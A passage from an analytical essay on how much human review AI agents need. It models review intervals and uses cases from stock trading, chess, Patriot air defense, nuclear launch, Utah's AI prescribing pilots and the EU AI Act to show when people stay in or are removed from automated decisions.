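The first term falls as checkpoints get further apart and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

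k = √(2c / (w(1 − p)))

If a review takes 15 minutes and each wasted step loses 1 minute, the best interval between reviews is about 55 steps at p = 0.99 and 173 at p = 0.999. Reducing the failure rate tenfold lengthens the best interval by a factor of only about 3.2, because the lead uses part of the improvement to reduce the number of bad stretches. The interval still grows much faster than logarithmically.

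The calculations so far assume that each review takes the same time, however much work it covers. Suppose the lead's 15 minutes per task in the invoicing project consist of 5 minutes setting the task and 10 minutes reviewing the result. The next table shows what happens if the lead combines the sixteen tasks into fewer, longer ones and the agent can complete them.

| Number of tasks | Human time if each review still takes 10 minutes | Limit on speedup | Human time if review grows with the task | Limit on speedup |
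|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 h | 10 | 4 h | 10 |
| 8 | 2 h | 20 | 3 h 20 min | 12 |
| 4 | 1 h | 40 | 3 h | 13 |
| 1 | 15 min | 160 | 2 h 45 min | 15 |

If review time grows in proportion to task length, the lead saves time only on setting tasks, and the limit can't rise above 15. If the time spent on instructions grows in proportion too, the lead saves no time. A task of 2 hours and 15 minutes that needs 15 minutes of human time yields 9 hours of machine work per human hour, and so does a task twice as long that needs 30 minutes.

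Review time could grow more slowly than Liang assumes if automatic tests cover most of the work or if the lead only samples the output. It could also grow faster, because the parts of a large change can interfere with one another. Ten changes to the database form 45 pairs that might conflict, and twenty form 190, so a lead who had to check every pair would spend about four times as long on a task twice the size.

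### Finished work per delegation at OpenAI

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's published figures on how often agents succeeded at tasks from the company's own researchers without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat the first group as 3-hour tasks and the second as 6-hour tasks, then in October each 3-hour task that a researcher delegated yielded an average of 0.46 × 3 = 1.4 hours of finished work, and each 6-hour task yielded 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 hours. The longer tasks gave about 52% more work per delegation, up from 13% in March.

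These are gains per task delegated. If the longer task takes more than 52% longer to specify and review, the researcher gets more finished work per hour of their own time from the shorter one. A task twice as long that took twice the human time would yield 24% less finished work per hour of that time. This calculation treats failed work as worthless and leaves out the time people spend discovering the failure, which could be greater for long tasks.

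Better agents may explain only part of the increase since March, because the mix of tasks also changed and researchers may have learned which ones to delegate. The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A researcher who reviewed both kinds of work at the same interval would review the monitoring too often or the coding too rarely.

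The October rates also suggest a 50% horizon below 4 hours for unassisted work at OpenAI, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap at 80% success. Extrapolating METR's trend, Naam calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September, 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI. This comparison is very sensitive to the share of requests that are impossible. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers delegate can't succeed, because the idea is wrong or the data don't exist, even a perfect agent couldn't succeed on more than 80% of them.

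Many of the longer successful tasks needed more than one human decision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks of the previous six months. It also found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. A 6-hour task with one instruction and one correction yields 3 hours of work per human decision, the same as a 3-hour task that the agent finishes after one instruction.

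## What has happened where human decisions slowed a competitive activity?

People still step in during many of the longer tasks at OpenAI, but a company in a hurry could stop them. The formula for the resulting gain in speed, 1 + s(N − 1), doesn't show whether companies would pursue that gain. Stock exchanges, chess players, armies and doctors have had to decide what to do when machines could act faster than the people directing them.

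### Electronic trading

Until the mid-2000s, most trades on the New York Stock Exchange involved a specialist, a person on the trading floor who matched buyers with sellers in particular stocks. Rival markets matched orders by computer. The exchange automated most of its trading in 2006 and 2007. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009.

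Competition and regulation were both part of the reason. Brokers could send orders to faster markets, and under a rule the SEC adopted in 2005, markets could ignore a better price elsewhere unless a computer could trade at that price immediately. They could therefore bypass a price that depended on a human specialist.

Between the same two dates, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25%. Most of the fall came after the exchange automated, so slow specialists can't have been the only cause. The specialists had also been of some use. The economists Terrence Hendershott and Pamela Moulton found that immediate trades became more expensive after automation, although prices reflected new information better.

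Without people in each trade, mistakes could also multiply faster. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital updated its software but missed one server, where old code began sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had to cover the loss itself and needed a rescue within days, so liability for mistakes doesn't guarantee that a firm will have someone watching for them.

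Exchanges and regulators responded to such failures by limiting what computers could do, without having people handle each trade again. Many of the limits followed the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. During the crash, an automatic rule in Chicago paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price then began to recover.

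- Brokers have to use automatic checks that block orders above preset limits. This rule already applied to Knight, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it.
- Each stock has a price band that moves with recent prices. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.
- All trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day.

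The last rule halted trading four times in March 2020. A 15-minute halt takes up about 4% of a trading day and happens only when prices collapse, whereas the specialists had delayed every order. But on August 24, 2015, exchanges stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, and the halts made it harder to work out what some of the funds were worth.

### Chess teams of people and computers

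In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The computers prevented the tactical mistakes that Kasparov was good at exploiting. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. They succeeded by choosing well which positions to examine and which program to trust.

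People disagree about when human partners stopped making chess programs stronger. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested in 2013 that this point might be near, but in a 2014 tournament, teams of people and programs still won more games than they lost against programs playing alone. In correspondence chess, players may use computers and have days for each move. Nearly all games between leading players now end in draws, which leaves a person few chances to improve on the program.

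Removing the person from a chess game saves time, which matters in a fast game but hardly matters in a correspondence game. Chess is therefore stronger evidence that people are removed when they no longer improve the decisions than that they are removed for being slow. Players could see from their results when a person no longer helped, and if they chose wrongly, they lost only a game.

People still play chess without computers, because the organizers of human tournaments forbid computer help and spectators want to watch people. The players are far weaker than chess programs but don't have to compete against them.

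### Automatic fire in air defense

The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), who worked with the system for more than 35 years as a psychologist for the US Army, explains in *Patriot Wars* that a ballistic missile attack is too complex and too fast for a person to direct each step. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another.

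The slides also suggest why an army might accept some wrong shots. Ignoring a real missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and 10 deaths, firing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever the chance that the target is a real missile exceeds about 1%. This assumes a very destructive missile, and the threshold would be higher for one aimed at an empty field.

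When the Army first deployed the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army became convinced that automatic mode worked. Hawley warned colleagues in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble, but he didn't persuade them. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

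In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. The second, a US Navy F-18, is the clearer example of automatic fire failing. After the first incident, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could check each target before the system fired. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them to fire. But the batteries under the battalion's command were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18 and killed its pilot.

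It is less clear whether the first shoot-down, of a British Tornado, was automatic. The MIT slides list both shoot-downs as probably automatic, but *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports an official finding that the missile crew fired, within the rules, after the aircraft's identification signal failed. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained, and parts of their communications equipment were still on the way to the region. A human decision did not protect the aircraft when the crew had only the machine's mistaken classification to go on.

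The system did the job that required speed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and probably destroyed every one. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same month, so the two wrong shots amounted to only about one per 20,000 flights. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that they made up 18% of all Patriot engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two errors would have made up about 0.2%. The board concluded that a largely automatic system suited a heavy missile attack, but that these conditions, with few missiles and many friendly aircraft, called for more human control.

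After the F-18 incident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley says getting permission often takes too long against a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that the units needed to stop, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. The restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

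An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because it thought the officer could have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He argues that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within a minute. With a poorly trained crew, he argues, a Patriot becomes "a de facto fully automated system". A developer who lets a coding agent run with automatic approval may have a similar problem, but usually has more time to repair the damage.

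### Nuclear launch

Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and officers act in pairs to carry it out. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. Detection and briefing take up some of that time, so a president who wanted to launch before the warheads landed might have only a few minutes to decide, and automation would save those minutes.

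The nuclear powers have so far left the decision to use nuclear weapons with people. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop", and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any such decision, but no treaty enforces either commitment. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed its leaders. According to the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but left the last step to officers in a bunker.

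One reason is that a country gains little by acting first if it can retaliate later. Submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them at sea doesn't need to launch within minutes. A country whose missiles an enemy could destroy on the ground has more reason to automate. An error would also do far more harm than one in trading, and nobody could pay compensation for it.

People have also caught errors. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. As in the American false alarm of 1980, a person used knowledge the warning system lacked. But two false alarms don't show how often a person would make the right choice, especially since a war started by mistake might have left nobody to record it.

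### AI prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review that loosen as the AI builds up a record. The table is based on the company's account in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

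| Stage | Physician review | Reviews per 1,000 prescriptions | Patient waits for a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription beforehand | 2,000 | Yes |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews each case afterward | 1,000 | No |
| Later patients | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | 100 or more | No |

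The second stage removes the delay for patients but still takes a lot of physicians' time. Only the third stage lets one physician cover many more patients. Reports differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), for example, describes a weekly sample in the third stage.

In a Utah pilot, an AI prescribes acne treatments, and patients get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes without waiting for an appointment. The company applied for the pilot, and the state agreed to suspend some of its licensing rules. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, cited long waits, high prices and a shortage of workers in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The state could tolerate some errors because the AI can only choose from approved treatments applied to the skin, for adults without severe acne.

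To reach the next stage, the AI has to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state has to approve in writing. A hundred patients are enough for a fair test of agreement, but could easily miss rare serious harm. If the true agreement rate were only 90%, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If one patient in 1,000 suffered serious harm, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no case among 100 patients, and a 61% chance among 500.

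The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 prescription requests handled by the company Legion before the prescriptions are issued, and the next 1,000 afterward. Legion's AI must agree with the physicians on more than 98% of the first group and more than 99% of the second.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. State officials refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. That will no longer be true in the pilot's second phase. The board could only advise, so the decision to loosen review was made by state officials rather than by the physicians whose work the AI was taking over.

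Liability for AI prescribing is unsettled, so a physician who may have to answer for a prescription has a good reason to want to see it first. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to escape responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a statement that Doctronic accepts liability along with its physicians, and that a physician's name will stay on prescriptions even when the AI decides alone. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor.

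Nolla says the first stage will last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third could not begin before December 28, 2026. The pilot therefore shows how a state planned to loosen human review, but it does not yet show whether this is safe.

### Rules that require human oversight

A rule that applies to every competitor can keep people involved even when each company would gain by removing them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, reject its output and stop it.

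Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so an employer could comply while its AI ranked thousands of applicants without a pause. The main exception covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which sets a minimum time for each case. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities.

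These duties have yet to take effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment delayed the Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. During these delays of 16 months and a year, companies may build their work around AI systems that nobody designed for human oversight.

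Countries have made less progress on weapons. On October 29, 2026, 163 of them voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The chair of a committee at an upcoming UN conference had proposed negotiating rules by 2028. But the conference's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

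After an all-night session, states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed on November 21 only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, and seven had led a push to negotiate one within a year. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

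The decision starts a process for writing rules, but it doesn't require any country to keep a person in control of its weapons. It also illustrates how hard such a race is to settle by agreement, since the countries with the most to gain from speed can refuse to join.

### Which conditions went with keeping people

The table compares the five cases of removal and retention. The ratings are rough judgments.

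| Case | Advantage of speed over rivals | Cost of an error | Who answers for it | Ease of checking the machine | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic trading | Large | Mostly money | The trading firm | Easy for profits, hard for rare failures | Strategies, limits and responses to halts |
| Chess with computers | Small in slow games | A lost game | The team | Easy | Moves in human-only games |
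| Patriot missiles | Large against missiles | Lives, whether it fires or not | Crews and commanders | Hard, because attacks are rare | Permission to fire, after 2003 |
| Nuclear launch | Small if submarines can retaliate | Perhaps millions of lives | National leaders | Almost impossible | Every launch |
| Acne prescriptions | Some, through shorter waits | Usually small | The company, perhaps physicians | Easy for agreement, hard for rare harm | Every prescription at first, later a sample |

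Whether people stayed in control depended on the danger of waiting as well as the danger of errors. Errors can kill in both air defense and nuclear war, but the Army used automatic fire in air defense because waiting could kill too. People kept the nuclear decision where a country could safely wait. The Air Force likewise took back control of the Patriot when few enemy missiles remained, so the delay posed little risk.

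People were easier to remove where the system's performance was easy to check. Chess players could see from thousands of games when their help no longer improved their programs' play, and Utah will allow less review once the AI's decisions have matched physicians' often enough. Nobody can build up a similar record for nuclear launches. But the Patriot had no long record against real attacks either, and the Army trusted it too much because of its early success.

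Having an authority over all the competitors also helped. Trading halts apply to every firm, so none loses business by obeying, and chess organizers can disqualify players who use a computer. Liability was less closely linked to the outcome. Knight was liable for its own losses and still left its computers unsupervised, while no court could hold a national leader liable for a nuclear war.

These patterns come from famous cases, which may differ from ordinary ones. Investigators study spectacular failures such as the F-18, but they rarely study a company that quietly automates an approval or keeps one. The cases also differ in several conditions at once. Nuclear launch differs from trading in the value of speed, the harm from errors, liability and ease of checking, so we can't tell which difference mattered by comparing the two. Even if each of these four conditions had only two values, there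 would be 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five.

None of the older cases involved a machine that could take over nearly all the work of the people overseeing it, as AI agents might. To learn how often human steps remain in place, researchers would have to choose a large group of activities before knowing the outcome and follow them for years. Utah's pilots could be a small start, because the state sets the conditions for looser review in advance. Utah would need to publish the results of every pilot, including those that fail or go back to full review.
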